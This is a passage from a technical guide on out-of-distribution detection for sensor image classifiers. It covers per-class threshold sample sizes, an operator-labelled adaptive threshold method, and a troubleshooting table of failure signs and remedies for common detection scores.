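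Small data sets rarely have enough images for this. The 59-image rule applies to each class, so ten classes need 590 independent held-out images. Even then, the chance that all ten classes stay within the 5% limit is only about 61%. That chance falls to about 1% with 20 images per class, and raising it to 95% takes 103 per class.

A single threshold is therefore the safer starting point for most sensor classifiers. Counting false alarms by predicted class will show whether most come from one class, which can get its own threshold once it has enough held-out images. These images should be grouped by predicted class, even when the prediction is wrong, because the true class is unknown once the classifier is deployed.

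### Thresholds that learn from an operator

People who review flagged images can supply the OOD examples that were missing at the start. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses the reviewers' labels to limit the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, which isn't possible with ID images alone.

An expert labels every flagged input and a random 20% of the accepted ones. Each OOD input found among the accepted ones counts five times to account for those not checked. The system then picks the most permissive threshold for which the estimated share of OOD inputs accepted, plus a margin for sampling error, is at most 5%. The full method also uses the labels to train a small network that replaces the original score. On CIFAR-10, replacing the energy score this way raised the share of ID images accepted by more than 40% compared with adapting the threshold alone.

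The system flags every input until the margin falls below 5%. At 95% confidence, the formula in the paper's proof requires about 16,000 OOD inputs to reach that point, even with only one possible threshold. The experiments used a smaller, tuned margin that has no proof behind it and would need about 800. A sensor that encounters a few unknown vehicles a month would never collect that many, but its operators could still use the labeled examples to compare scores.

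The proof also assumes that the kind of OOD input never changes. When Yamada and colleagues switched from far-OOD to near-OOD images, the detector accepted too many OOD images until it adapted. The retrained score at first did worse than a fixed one because it had specialized in far-OOD images. They assumed that the expert's labels are always correct and did not test covariate shift.

### Signs of failure

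The causes in the table are the likeliest ones, and more than one can apply at once.

| Score | Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | flags many known objects that the network misclassifies | inaccurate classifier | try k-NN, or accept these flags as useful warnings |
| MSP | accepts noise or pictures from other sensors | softmax ignores the overall level of the logits | add a feature distance |
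| Energy, maximum logit | most false alarms come from one class | typical logits differ between classes | separate threshold for that class, if it has enough images |
| Energy, maximum logit | unfamiliar images get very low scores | a few extreme features raise the logits | try ReAct or a feature distance |
| Mahalanobis | rejects nearly all new images of known objects | too few images for the covariance, or a threshold from training images | shrinkage and held-out images |
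| Mahalanobis | accepts blank images | short feature vectors | scale features to unit length |
| Mahalanobis | detects new sensors but not new object types | directions without class information dominate | relative Mahalanobis or k-NN |
| k-NN | flags far more known objects in use than in testing | near-copies of the held-out images among the stored ones | split by vehicle or recording |
| k-NN | gets worse as k rises | k exceeds the number of distinct views in a small class | lower k |
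| k-NN | accepts one particular unknown object | stray or mislabeled training images | inspect its nearest neighbors |
| ReAct | does worse than plain energy | known objects also produce extreme features | higher percentile, or plain energy |
| ASH, SCALE | AUROC below 0.5 | features with negative values, or stronger top features in known objects | plain energy or a feature distance |
| ViM | residuals of training images close to zero | principal subspace too large for the features or the training set | fewer dimensions |
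| Any | AUROC far below 0.5 in every split | possibly a reversed sign | check the code against the definition |
| Any | AUROC stays high with the objects blanked out | the score responds to the background | vary or mask the background |
| Any | every score misses the same withheld class | the network gives it the features of a known class | earlier layers, another encoder, or training with auxiliary images |
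| Any | flags rise suddenly at a new site | changed conditions | check accuracy there, then collect new held-out images |
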